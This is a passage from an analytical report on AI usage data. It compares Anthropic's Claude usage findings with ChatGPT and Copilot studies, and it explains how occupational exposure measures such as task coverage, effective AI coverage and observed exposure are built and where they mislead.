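The marketing news site PPC Land gives the US average used for comparison as $37.30 an hour, which would put the February figure for Claude.ai 28% above it. The real difference is probably larger, because the $37.30 seems to come from a different survey or a later date than Anthropic's task wages. Anthropic takes those from a government pay survey for May 2024, in which the average US wage was $67,920 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025). That is about $32.65 an hour over a working year of 2,080 hours, and the February figure is 47% above that.

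Programming accounts for some of this premium but probably not all of it. It made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February. Programming tasks would have to pay about $76 an hour for the other conversations to average $32.65. That is close to the $80 that marketing managers earn and well above the average for computer occupations.

The wage figures support the idea that people use Claude more for the kinds of work that educated people do, since pay and schooling tend to go together. They are cruder than task education in one respect, because every task that belongs to a single occupation gets that occupation's wage. A legal secretary's database search gets a legal secretary's wage, even though the education model treats it as lawyers' work. Like the task shares, the wage figures describe the occupation and not the user, so a game that a teenager programs as a hobby gets a software worker's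 wage.

On Claude.ai, the average fell by $1.40, or about 3%, between January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic attributes this mostly to more casual questions and to coding moving to the API. It sees this as a normal adoption pattern, in which early users have specialized, high-value uses and later users bring a wider range of requests. On the API, the average rose by 20 cents between August and February, which is too small a change to support much of a conclusion.

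### Work, coursework and personal use

In November 2025, less than half of Claude.ai use was for work, and that share barely changed by February.

| Purpose | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 45% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal | 35% | 42% |

The February shares add up to 99% because of rounding. On the API, work made up 74% of records in November.

School holidays explain only part of the fall in coursework. Anthropic found that coursework's share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break, but also by 5 points where term was in session. The time of term may also matter, since mid-November is close to final deadlines at many universities and early February is often the start of a new term.

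New users also contributed, because the February sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many people who had never used Claude. But the increase in personal chats can't explain the whole change. If the number of work and coursework chats had stayed the same while personal use grew to 42% of the total, work would have fallen to about 41% and coursework to about 17%. Instead, work held at 45% and coursework fell to 12%, so coursework also shrank relative to work.

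Personal use seems to have stayed above its November level. Averaging the weekday and weekend shares in the June report over a full week gives around 39%. That number covers both chat and Cowork, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

A shift from coursework to personal use could explain most of the fall in the average schooling needed to read a prompt, from 12.2 to 11.9 years. The shift amounted to about 7% of conversations. If coursework prompts took four more years of schooling to read than personal ones, the shift would lower the average by 0.28 years, almost the whole drop. Anthropic's text doesn't give an average for each purpose, but a four-year gap is plausible, since the figure is 9.1 years for personal life management and more than 16 for academic papers. The decline therefore probably doesn't mean that people who use Claude for work started writing simpler requests.

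### Why the education category is not evidence of educated users

The Educational Instruction and Library group, which includes teachers, professors and librarians, accounts for 15% of Claude.ai conversations. Most of these are for coursework or teaching materials, according to Anthropic. So although many people in these occupations have postgraduate degrees, the group's share doesn't necessarily mean that highly educated people are among Claude's heaviest users.

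The classification almost inevitably treats students' requests as the work of a paid occupation, because O*NET describes paid occupations and being a student isn't one. When a 16-year-old asks Claude to explain photosynthesis before a test, the closest match is probably a teacher's or tutor's task. The conversation then counts as work in a profession that usually requires a degree, and the wage measure values it at that profession's pay.

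The category also leaves out some coursework. Programming assignments, for instance, would normally count as Computer and Mathematical. Coursework made up 19% of conversations in November and the category made up 15%, so at least 4% of all conversations were coursework that Claude matched to another group. The true figure must be higher, because part of the 15% was teachers preparing lessons.

In the June data, coursework conversations most often produced documents and reports (21%), explanations (20%), educational materials (11%) and academic papers (6%). The label "educational materials" could refer to either a student's revision notes or a teacher's worksheet.

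Students may raise the 14.4-year average for task education. A task counts towards that average once it passes the privacy threshold. If enough students ask for help that resembles a professor's task, it counts with a professor's level of schooling, even if no professor has used Claude for it.

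## Is the pattern true of AI in general or only of Claude?

The large share of programming is partly specific to Claude. People mostly use ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to write, edit and look things up, and programming is a much smaller share of their use than of Claude's. The link between education and AI use is more general, since surveys about ChatGPT show it too.

### Two explanations for the programming share

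One explanation is that language models suit programming unusually well. Code is text, and a programmer can often check it within seconds by running it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes software as a field where AI output is useful and comparatively easy to verify. If this explanation is right, programmers should also use other companies' models heavily for code, and keep doing so as AI spreads beyond programmers.

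The other explanation is that Anthropic's products and customers lean towards programmers. If so, programming should make up a small share of use on assistants with a broader user base, and its share on Claude should fall as Claude's own user base broadens.

A service's overall programming share can't separate how useful the model is to programmers from who uses the service. If a million people who never write code join, the share falls, even if the model is as useful to programmers as before. Data on what programmers do with other products, and on which model they pick when they have a choice, is more informative.

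### What people do with ChatGPT and Copilot

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied consumer use up to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. A language model sorted individual messages into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming made up 4.2%. Among work messages, writing was the largest category at about 40%, and technical help, which includes programming, made up 10%.

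Microsoft researchers have studied two products. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a random sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. GPT-4o matched each conversation to every relevant entry on O*NET's list of 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations. People most often wanted to learn something, communicate or write.

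The newer study, *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant that comes with Microsoft's office software. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to label the intent of 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. Requests for information and for edits to existing text made up almost 60%. When the researchers mapped their categories onto OpenAI's, technical help made up 14%. At least 82% of this product's use is for work, so the best comparison is with ChatGPT's work messages, 10% of which were technical help.

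*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) sorts 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that buy ChatGPT into 60 kinds of task. In a given week, more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing, and nearly half did "technical digital work". These figures are shares of users, and one user can count under several tasks, so they tend to be larger than shares of messages.

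| Product and period | Sample | Programming | Leading uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 1 million conversations | 34% (all tasks of computing occupations) | Software, coursework and teaching |
| ChatGPT consumer plans, to July 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | 4.2% of messages; technical help is 10% of work messages | Practical guidance, information, writing |
| Bing Copilot, January to September 2024 | About 100,000 conversations | Not among the leading uses | Learning, communicating, writing |
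| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, February 2026 | 175,274 prompts | Technical help is 14% of prompts | Information, editing text |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, to March 2026 | 8.7 million messages | Nearly half of users do some technical work each week | Documentation, technical writing |

### How much of the gap comes from method

Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* compares programming's 4.2% share of all ChatGPT messages with its 33% share of work conversations on Claude. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second excludes non-work conversations. Programming made up 36% of all Claude conversations in August 2025, more than eight times its share of ChatGPT messages.

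That ratio is still misleading, because Anthropic and OpenAI sort conversations differently. Anthropic uses O*NET labels, so a conversation about almost any computer problem is likely to count as the work of a computing occupation. OpenAI sorts conversations by topic, and its 4.2% covers only the programming topic.

Anthropic's request clusters are closer to OpenAI's topics. The software development cluster held about 15% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025. Of those, 64% were for work, against 46% of all conversations, so the cluster made up about 21% of work conversations (0.15 × 0.64 ÷ 0.46). That is about twice ChatGPT's 10%. The true ratio is probably higher, since other clusters may also contain code and ChatGPT's technical help includes some data analysis. With O*NET labels, programming makes up nearly half of Claude's work conversations, or about five times ChatGPT's figure.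 Programming's share of work use is therefore between two and five times as high on Claude as on ChatGPT, rather than eight times.

Anthropic's chat data also counts conversations, while OpenAI's counts messages, so a long debugging session counts once in the first but could add 30 messages to the second. If coding conversations run longer than others, OpenAI's method gives programming a larger share than Anthropic's would, and the real gap between the two companies' shares is wider than the reported one.

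Tomlinson and colleagues criticize Anthropic's approach on similar grounds. They argue that matching use to the tasks of particular occupations makes it harder to identify abilities that many occupations share, such as fixing a spreadsheet, which accountants, teachers and shop owners all do. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares the three companies' methods and reports that Microsoft and OpenAI both use O*NET's broader work activities instead. In a related criticism, Bick and co-authors found that chat classifiers put too much use under generic tasks. Microsoft's method has this problem too. Editing written materials made up 22% of what users wanted from Microsoft 365 Copilot, though few jobs have editing as an official activity.

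Anthropic has kept its task mapping but added other measures. Tomlinson and colleagues note that later Index reports adopted some ideas from their paper, including measures of success. The June 2026 report also added a classification by output, which does not use occupations.

### What programmers do

Programmers use other assistants for code too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* breaks down messages by department during companies' first 90 days with ChatGPT Enterprise. Coding made up 42% of messages from engineering, 25% from analytics, 13% from design, 3% from sales and 1% from legal. Engineers used ChatGPT for code three times as much as for writing.

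Software and IT staff devoted only 20% of their Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts to programming, which probably reflects the product more than the staff. Counts and colleagues found that programming's share fell over the summer of 2025. They suggest, but haven't confirmed, that developers may have moved to GitHub Copilot and other tools built into code editors. A low share in an office assistant may therefore mean only that programmers write their code elsewhere, possibly with Claude.

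The department figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of users affects coding's share of messages. Coding averaged about 5.5% of messages across the 13 less technical departments. In Chatterji and colleagues' study of organizations, engineering and technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average firm. If coding accounts for 42% of their messages and 5.5% of everyone else's, it makes up 9.5% of all messages. About 30% of Claude's users have computing jobs, and the same calculation with that share gives 16%.

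Claude's larger number of programmers would therefore explain much, but not all, of the difference between ChatGPT's 10% and the 21% from Claude's software cluster. The rest would have to come from Claude users bringing more code to Claude than people with the same jobs bring to ChatGPT. This estimate is loose because many users in the ChatGPT study had no usable job title, which probably makes the 11% too low, and because it assumes that everyone sends the same number of messages.

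Studies of ChatGPT also miss much of the coding that people do with OpenAI's models, because it happens in Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026. Among users in organizations, the share was 17.3%, and Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens those users received from ChatGPT and Codex combined. Software work is the largest part of Codex use, though people also use it for documents and data. OpenAI's business customers therefore look much more like Anthropic's when Codex is included.

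The clearest evidence that programmers favour Claude comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models from competing companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming grew from about 11% of tokens earlier in 2025 to more than half by November. A Google classifier labelled a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's tokens, compared with 58% for OpenAI's models. For Google's models, programming alone was about 18%. Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period.

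These developers could have sent their code to any of the models, and they sent most of it to Claude, so the difference isn't only due to Anthropic's own website attracting programmers. It could be due to Claude's quality at coding, its reputation or its compatibility with popular tools, but the data don't show which.

OpenRouter's figures exaggerate how often people ask for code. Programming prompts there are three to four times as long as general ones, so if programming makes up half of all tokens, it would make up only 20–25% of requests. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually technical.

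Both explanations are partly right. Coding is a leading use of any company's model when many of its users are developers, but Claude has more developers among its users and gets more of their coding work. Programming's share of Claude use, a third or more, shouldn't be taken as its share of AI use in general.

### Education and use at work

Surveys of workers are better than usage logs for comparing groups because they include people who don't use AI. OpenAI cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 28% of employed US adults used ChatGPT at work. The share was 45% for workers with a postgraduate degree, 38% for those with a bachelor's degree and 17% for those with a high school education or less.

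Programmers can't account for this difference, since computing occupations make up only about 4% of US jobs. If 40% of workers have degrees, 40% of those graduates use ChatGPT at work, and every computing worker is a graduate who uses it, then computing workers would be a tenth of graduates. Excluding them would lower the rate among graduates from 40% to 33%, still almost twice the 17% for workers who didn't go to college.

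Usage data also show a lot of AI use in well-educated occupations that has nothing to do with code. Chatterji and colleagues found that work use of ChatGPT is more common among educated users in highly paid professional occupations, even though programming is a small part of that use. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, marketing staff devoted 35% of their prompts to editing text and 2% to programming, and legal staff devoted 32% and 1%.

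The link between education and AI use therefore holds more widely than the programming share does. It differs slightly from Anthropic's finding, because the survey compares people, while Anthropic's figure of 14.4 years of schooling applies to tasks.

Tomlinson and colleagues gave each occupation an "AI applicability score", based on whether its activities appear in Copilot use, how often the AI completes them and how much of each it can cover. The correlation between that score and wages was only 0.13. Sales and office support jobs scored high, although many of them pay modestly. This seems to conflict with the lower AI use among less educated workers, but the score measures where AI could help, not who uses it. A receptionist's work may suit AI very well even if the receptionist has never used a chatbot. Together, the two results suggest that less educated workers use AI less for reasons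 other than what it can do, such as access, habit or their employer's rules.

Only a minority of workers also used AI regularly at work when these surveys took place. Counts and colleagues cite work by Bick, Blandin and Deming in which 23% of US workers used AI for their jobs every week in 2024, and a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40% used it at work at least a few times a year but only 19% every week. Adoption has probably grown since, and the gradient may have changed with it.

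### Who uses Claude?

Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of about 9,700 people is the best description of Claude's users. About 30% of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% of respondents were women.

That last figure is very different from ChatGPT's. According to Entrepreneur, most ChatGPT users are now women, although 80% were men when it launched. The number of programmers doesn't explain the difference, because even if every respondent with a computing job were a man, women would be only 17% of the other 70% of respondents.

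Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population, and it probably doesn't represent Claude's users very well either. Anthropic invited a random sample, but people with a strong interest in AI may have been more willing to answer. Anthropic then removed anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. That made the link between answers and usage more reliable, but it also removed many casual users, who are probably less likely to be programmers. The sample of 9,700 keeps random error small but doesn't correct either problem.

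If women are under-represented among the respondents, the survey's figures will overstate both coding and automation. Compared with men in similar occupations, the share of women's sessions that were in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower, and the share that were automated was 7.3 points lower.

### Do casual users follow technical ones?

Anthropic explains recent changes in Claude use with an adoption curve, in which technical users come first and casual users follow. If this is right, Claude resembles ChatGPT at an earlier stage, and programming should keep falling as a share of Claude use.

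The spread of personal use only partly fits this account. In February 2026, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. If that difference is typical, replacing every year-old user with a new one would raise personal use by six points. Personal use actually rose by seven points since November, and most users were surely not new.

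Personal use grew as a share of conversations partly because coursework's share fell. With coursework excluded, personal use still rose from 43% to 48% of the remaining conversations. That is a large change for new users alone to have caused in three months, so existing users probably shifted toward personal use too.

Chatterji and colleagues found a similar shift on ChatGPT, where non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of use. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from people who already had accounts, whose use became more personal the longer they stayed. The adoption curve describes a change in who uses AI, but on ChatGPT, changes in how existing users used it contributed more to the shift.

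Technical help also fell from 18% to just over 10% of work messages on ChatGPT in a year, according to the blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025). Growth in personal chats can't have caused this, because the percentages cover only work messages. Either more people in less technical jobs joined, as the adoption curve predicts, or programmers moved their coding to other tools. The decline in programming's share on Claude.ai has the same two possible causes.

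Codex offers a cleaner test because it is a coding tool, so programmers have less reason to leave it. Johnston and colleagues found that its weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who mainly used it for something other than software development. The adoption curve seems to hold for Codex, though developers remain an important group of users.

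### Anthropic's interest, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic has a commercial stake in these results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* points out that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, because that attracts users and investors. A finding that people use Claude for work that requires more education and pays well also helps Anthropic market it.

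The same caution applies to nearly every usage study of a rival product, because the company's own staff wrote or co-wrote it. Counts and colleagues, for example, describe work for which people rarely use Copilot as a "next frontier" for adoption. Anthropic has also published results that don't obviously help its sales, such as the falling average wage of Claude.ai tasks and the lower success rate of software requests. That makes deliberate selection less likely, but it doesn't rule out subtler bias in what Anthropic chose to measure.

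Anthropic publishes its totals by task, place and type of interaction, so outsiders can redo the later steps of the analysis. Yin and Ogut did so and found a different trend in programming's share. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) combines about 1.9 million chat and API records from August 2025 into a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. Chat supplies 50.5% of those records and the API 49.5%, but the split comes from how Anthropic drew its samples, not from real traffic. Any result that pools the two without reweighting them therefore depends partly on that sampling choice.

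The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't repeat the earlier steps, check whether Claude labeled a conversation correctly, or recover what the privacy rules removed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses the published data to label each task as automated or augmented, whichever is more common. For the task of calculating order costs and sending invoices, 68% of conversations were automated, none were recorded as augmented, and the other 32% were "filtered", with no interaction type given.

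In 2026 Anthropic also ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use. Unlike users of the public dataset, these groups could choose the questions, but they too received only aggregate results.

Neither the dataset nor the pilot can show how people who don't use Claude would use it. Microsoft's researchers describe a related limit of consumer chatbot logs, which they argue can only partly show how people use AI in their jobs. Anthropic gives the limits of usage data as a reason for adding its survey, but the survey also reaches only Claude users.

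## Which occupations are covered most, and what work is left to people?

Shares of conversations show what people use Claude for, but a task that is rare in Claude's traffic can still take up most of someone's working day. Anthropic therefore also takes the list of tasks that O*NET gives for an occupation and estimates how much of that list people do with Claude. Its three measures of this kind rank some occupations quite differently.

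### Task coverage and the 49% figure

The simplest measure is task coverage, the share of an occupation's O*NET tasks that appear in the Claude data. In data from January 2025, 36% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks covered, and about 4% had at least three-quarters covered. The share of jobs with at least a quarter covered rose to 49% in Anthropic's January 2026 report.

"Jobs" here appears to mean occupations, each counted once. An occupation with 5,000 workers would then count as much as one with 3 million, so 49% of jobs could include well over or well under half of all workers. The figure also doesn't show that people in those occupations use AI. A task enters the data once 15 conversations in the sample match it, and those conversations can come from students, hobbyists or people like the shop owner, whose repair counted toward a programmer's task.

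The 49% figure is based on pooled data from all the reports so far, so it can rise but never fall. Suppose four of an occupation's 20 tasks appear in the first sample, and a later sample contains three of those tasks and one new one. Each sample covers only 20% of the occupation's tasks, but the pooled data cover five tasks, or 25%, which is enough for the occupation to count towards the 49%.

The rise from 36% therefore reflects both people using Claude for more kinds of work and Anthropic sampling over a longer period, and the published figures don't separate the two. The next sample, from February 2026, added another million chat conversations, but Anthropic found that the pooled figure barely changed because almost every task in the sample had appeared before. That could mean that Claude's use had stopped spreading to new tasks, or only that the earlier samples had already captured most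 of the tasks people bring to a chatbot. Comparing samples of equal size, each counted separately, would measure the spread better.

Axios wrote that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" in at least a quarter of their tasks. It at first dated the 36% to three months earlier, which made the growth look about three times as fast as it was, and later corrected the date to early 2025. Goldman (2026), in *Worried about AI taking your job?*, a newsletter from the magazine Fortune, printed 44% instead of 49% and attributed the 36% to "the last report", though it came from the first. Both accounts also described what AI can do, whereas Anthropic had counted tasks for which some people had used Claude, whether or not Claude did them well.

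### Effective AI coverage

Task coverage treats all of an occupation's tasks as equal, so a form that someone fills in once a year counts as much as the work that fills every morning. It also ignores whether Claude succeeds. The January report's second measure, effective AI coverage, tries to fix both problems. It estimates the share of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

effective AI coverage = sum over covered tasks of (share of working time × success rate)

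A task's share of working time depends on how long it takes and how often it comes up. Claude estimated the durations in Anthropic's earlier work on productivity. Workers reported the frequencies in O*NET surveys. The success rate is based on Claude's judgement of the conversations that match the task.

Data entry keyers, who type information from documents into computer systems, show how much this changes. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the Claude data, so their task coverage is 22%. But one of those tasks, reading source documents and entering the data, takes more of their time than any other and has a high success rate. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the count of tasks.

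| Task | Hours a week | Success rate | Hours Claude could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from source documents | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| The other covered task | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Seven tasks absent from the Claude data | 12 | – | 0 |
| Total | 40 | – | 21.8 |

Effective coverage is 21.8 divided by 40, or about 55%, which is two and a half times the task coverage. Effective coverage can also be lower than task coverage. If Claude covered the eight smaller tasks with a 70% success rate but not the main one, task coverage would be 89% and effective coverage 26%.

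Data entry keyers have some of the highest effective coverage of any occupation. Medical transcriptionists and radiologists also have effective coverage well above their task coverage. A radiologist's two most time-consuming tasks are interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them, and Claude has a high success rate on both. Claude does little of the hands-on and administrative work that makes up the rest of the job.

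AI affects microbiologists less than their task coverage suggests. Claude covers half of their tasks, but not the laboratory research with specialized equipment that takes most of their time. Anthropic lists teachers and software developers in the same group. For teachers, the likely reason is the time they spend in front of a class. For developers, the reason may be that software requests succeed less often than average.

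In most occupations with high task coverage, effective coverage is lower, partly because it accounts for how often Claude succeeds. Even if Claude covered every task in a job, its average success rate of 67% would limit effective coverage to 67%.

The radiologist result needs particular caution because a high score is weak evidence that Claude could interpret images to a hospital's standard. A conversation can count as interpreting images if a patient uploads a scan and asks what it shows, or if a medical student practises on a textbook example. Claude then judges from the transcript whether its own reading was successful, usually without a radiologist's opinion for comparison.

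Effective coverage also leaves out API use, because Anthropic calculated it only from Claude.ai conversations. This excludes much of the work that companies have automated, including coding that programmers have moved to Claude Code. Anthropic suggests that API data could later help show which tasks businesses have built into their routine operations.

### Observed exposure

In March 2026 Anthropic published a third measure, observed exposure, which does include the API. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, present it as a measure of the risk that AI will displace workers. They wanted to know which tasks people are already automating at work, among those a language model could speed up.

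The calculation starts with a feasibility rating for each O*NET task. The ratings come from a 2023 study by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could achieve this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it couldn't achieve it at all. Observed exposure uses the rating only to exclude tasks that score 0, so tasks that score 0.5 and 1 count equally.

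The task must also have enough work-related use. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give the threshold as 100 observations, or about 0.0025% of the traffic. Massenkoff and McCrory count observations in the August and November 2025 data, combining work conversations on Claude.ai with API records. If several O*NET tasks are nearly identical, they split the count among those tasks.

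A task that passes both tests gets a weight for how people use Claude to do it. Fully automated use counts in full and augmentative use counts half, so a task with some of each falls in between. Finally, Massenkoff and McCrory average the task scores over the whole occupation, weighted by the share of time that each task takes. In symbols, if *w* is a task's share of working time and *a* is its automation weight, between 0.5 and 1:

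observed exposure = sum of (*w* × *a*) over tasks that are feasible and have enough work use

Suppose that both of the invented data entry keyer's covered tasks pass the tests, that the main one is fully automated and that the smaller one is all augmentation. The first contributes 25 hours and the second 1.5, so observed exposure is 26.5 hours out of 40, or 66%. Effective coverage for the same week was 55% because, unlike observed exposure, it subtracts Claude's failures.

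Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, mainly because companies increasingly use the API to answer customers automatically. Data entry keyers score 67%, and financial analysts are also among the most exposed. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that have zero observed exposure, such as cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers.

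#### What the gap between 33% and 94% means

Massenkoff and McCrory also average the scores across occupational groups. Observed exposure is 33% for Computer and Mathematical occupations, while the feasibility ratings suggest that a language model could speed up 94% of the group's tasks. For office and administrative work, the feasible share is 90%. They conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability.

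The direction of that conclusion is right, but comparing 33% with 94% exaggerates the gap, because observed exposure gives augmentation half the weight of automation, while the feasible share has no such discount. If programmers used Claude for every feasible task and stayed involved each time, their group would score only 47%. A score of 33% therefore means that tasks with enough Claude use take up between 33% of the group's working time (if all the use is automated) and 66% (if none of it is).

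The 94% is the share of tasks that a language model could theoretically help a person finish in half the time, so a programmer might still spend half a day on a task that used to take a whole one. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, instead describes it as the share of tasks that models are theoretically capable of "handling". According to Mouchel and colleagues, the 2023 ratings classed 13.5% of all O*NET tasks as ones a model could speed up alone and 41.4% as ones that also need other software or the ability to process images.

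Angelo also says that 30% of workers have zero exposure because their jobs involve physical work that no language model can do. This is a fair description of cooking or repairing motorcycles, but zero exposure shows only that a job's tasks didn't have enough recorded use. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, which the 2023 study rates as fully feasible but which they haven't observed Claude doing. The obstacle could be the law, a pharmacy's software or the need for someone to check the result.

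People may instead be doing the task with another company's product. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) makes the general point that observed use depends on the platform and on who has adopted it, so such data can complement but not replace estimates of what AI could do. A lawyer's use of a specialized legal service adds nothing to observed exposure, however much of the work that service does.

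### Why the measures rank occupations differently

| Measure | A task counts if | Weight of each task | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | It passes the privacy threshold of 15 conversations | Equal | All reports pooled, for the 49% |
| Effective AI coverage | It passes the same threshold | Time and frequency × success rate | Claude.ai |
| Observed exposure | It is feasible and has at least 100 work-related uses | Time × automation weight | Claude.ai work use and API |

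Data entry keyers rank high on both of the newer measures because both take working time into account. The two measures differ on software work. Computer programmers rank highest on observed exposure, while software developers, a closely related occupation that the official classification lists separately, rank lower once Anthropic takes success into account.

Two invented jobs show how effective coverage and observed exposure can rank occupations in opposite orders. In each job, tasks that Claude covers take up 80% of working time. In the first, people automate all of those tasks and Claude succeeds 60% of the time, so effective coverage is 48% and observed exposure is 80%. In the second, people work through the tasks with Claude and it succeeds 80% of the time, so effective coverage is 64% and observed exposure is 40%. The first job resembles coding, and the second resembles editing or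 advice. Which job is more "exposed" depends on whether the word refers to work that Claude does well or work that people hand over.

Observed exposure seems better than effective coverage for predicting job losses. It excludes homework and hobbies, and it includes the API, where businesses automate work on a large scale. It ignores whether Claude fails at a task, which is a weakness, but a smaller one than it looks, because a company is unlikely to keep sending thousands of requests for a task that Claude usually gets wrong. Effective coverage is a better measure of how much of a job Claude could do if everyone in it used Claude, but only if Claude judges its own success reliably.

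The measures also use different thresholds. More than 3,000 tasks appeared in the Claude.ai data in November 2025 alone. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 1,288 of the tasks they could match to observed exposure, or 7.6%, scored above zero. An occupation can therefore be in the 49% because of a few rare requests and still have an observed exposure of zero.

#### How much depends on the researchers' choices

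Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made judgement calls at every step, such as how much use is "significant" and how much more automation should count than augmentation. They report that the ranking of occupations stays almost the same under many alternative choices. That supports comparisons such as "programmers are more exposed than accountants" better than it supports the 75% figure. Counting augmentation in full, for example, would lower no occupation's score and would probably raise most of those above zero.

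Mouchel and colleagues varied how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with additional software or image processing, then counted the US workers in occupations with a feasibility score above 0.5. Using the 2023 ratings, they counted 5.5 million workers with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle which amount of credit is right, because the question is how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today.

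Observed exposure mostly avoids this problem, since it counts a task only when people are already using Claude for it. But it has another problem, because it relies on 2023 ratings of models from early that year. Eloundou and co-authors assumed that a model working alone could read at most 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events. Filtering out the tasks they rated as not feasible removes little, though, because those tasks account for only 3% of Claude use.

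The ratings are much less useful for predicting which feasible tasks people bring to Claude. Mouchel and colleagues compared feasible tasks that had enough Claude use with those that didn't. Given one of each, the 2023 rating ranks the used task higher about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. So the gap between feasible and observed work probably won't close steadily from the highest-rated tasks down.

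Newer ratings give some occupations very different scores. Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) rate every task again, using recent news and research about AI and assuming a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in office software. They then weighted the models to fit Anthropic's data on observed use. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, because live interaction or physical work takes up most of their time. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89.

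This newer index put nearly a quarter of the tasks with positive scores in Anthropic's data in its lowest class, meaning no meaningful exposure to AI, although all seven models gave the same rating in only 46 cases. Most of the tasks in that quarter include some drafting or record-keeping, but that is not the slow part of the work. If a nurse has Claude tidy up notes after treating a patient, the conversation might match a nursing task, but the treatment takes as long as before. If enough people did this, all three of Anthropic's measures would count the whole task as covered.

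### What remains if the covered tasks disappear

Coverage measures how much of a job Claude touches, but the effect on workers also depends on which tasks it touches. Losing routine paperwork changes a job differently from losing its most demanding analysis. To compare the two in the January report, Appel and colleagues took the estimated schooling for each O*NET task, removed every task that appears in the Claude.ai data, and calculated how the average schooling for each occupation changed.

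For most occupations the average fell, which Anthropic calls deskilling. This follows from the finding that covered tasks average 14.4 years of schooling and all tasks average 13.2. How far the average falls across the economy depends on how much work the exercise deletes. If the covered tasks made up a quarter of all work, the remaining tasks would average 12.8 years:

(13.2 − 0.25 × 14.4) ÷ 0.75 = 12.8

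If they made up 40%, the remainder would average 12.4 years. These shares are only illustrative, but they suggest a drop of less than one year, which is small compared with the changes in some individual jobs.

The report's main examples are technical writers, travel agents and real estate managers. The predictions in the last column are based on a framework from *Expertise*, a 2025 working paper by the economists Autor and Thompson, with schooling used as a stand-in for expertise.

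| Occupation | Tasks removed (years of schooling) | Tasks left | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field (18.7); reviewing published material (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) | Wages fall, employment rises |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5); calculating travel costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) | Wages fall, employment rises |
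| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8); checking rents against the market (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architecture firms; meeting boards | Wages rise, employment falls |

Employment would rise in a job that loses its most skilled tasks because more people could do the work that remains. If technical writing no longer required someone to analyse a specialist field, for example, more people could do it, and competition between them would push down pay. In real estate management, by contrast, losing the record-keeping would leave negotiation and dealing with boards, which fewer people can do, so pay would rise.

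Several teaching occupations also become less skilled in this exercise. Claude covers grading, advising students, writing grant applications and research, which leaves teachers with delivering lectures in person and managing a classroom. These remaining tasks are classed as less skilled, though teachers might not see them that way.

Anthropic presents the result as a signal of AI's most immediate effects. It says it isn't necessarily predicting deskilling, since the labour market could adjust in ways the exercise leaves out.

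### How far to trust the exercise

#### Covered tasks may not disappear

The exercise removes any task that passes the 15-conversation threshold, even if people rarely use Claude for it. More than half of Claude.ai conversations are augmentation, so a person still did part of the task.

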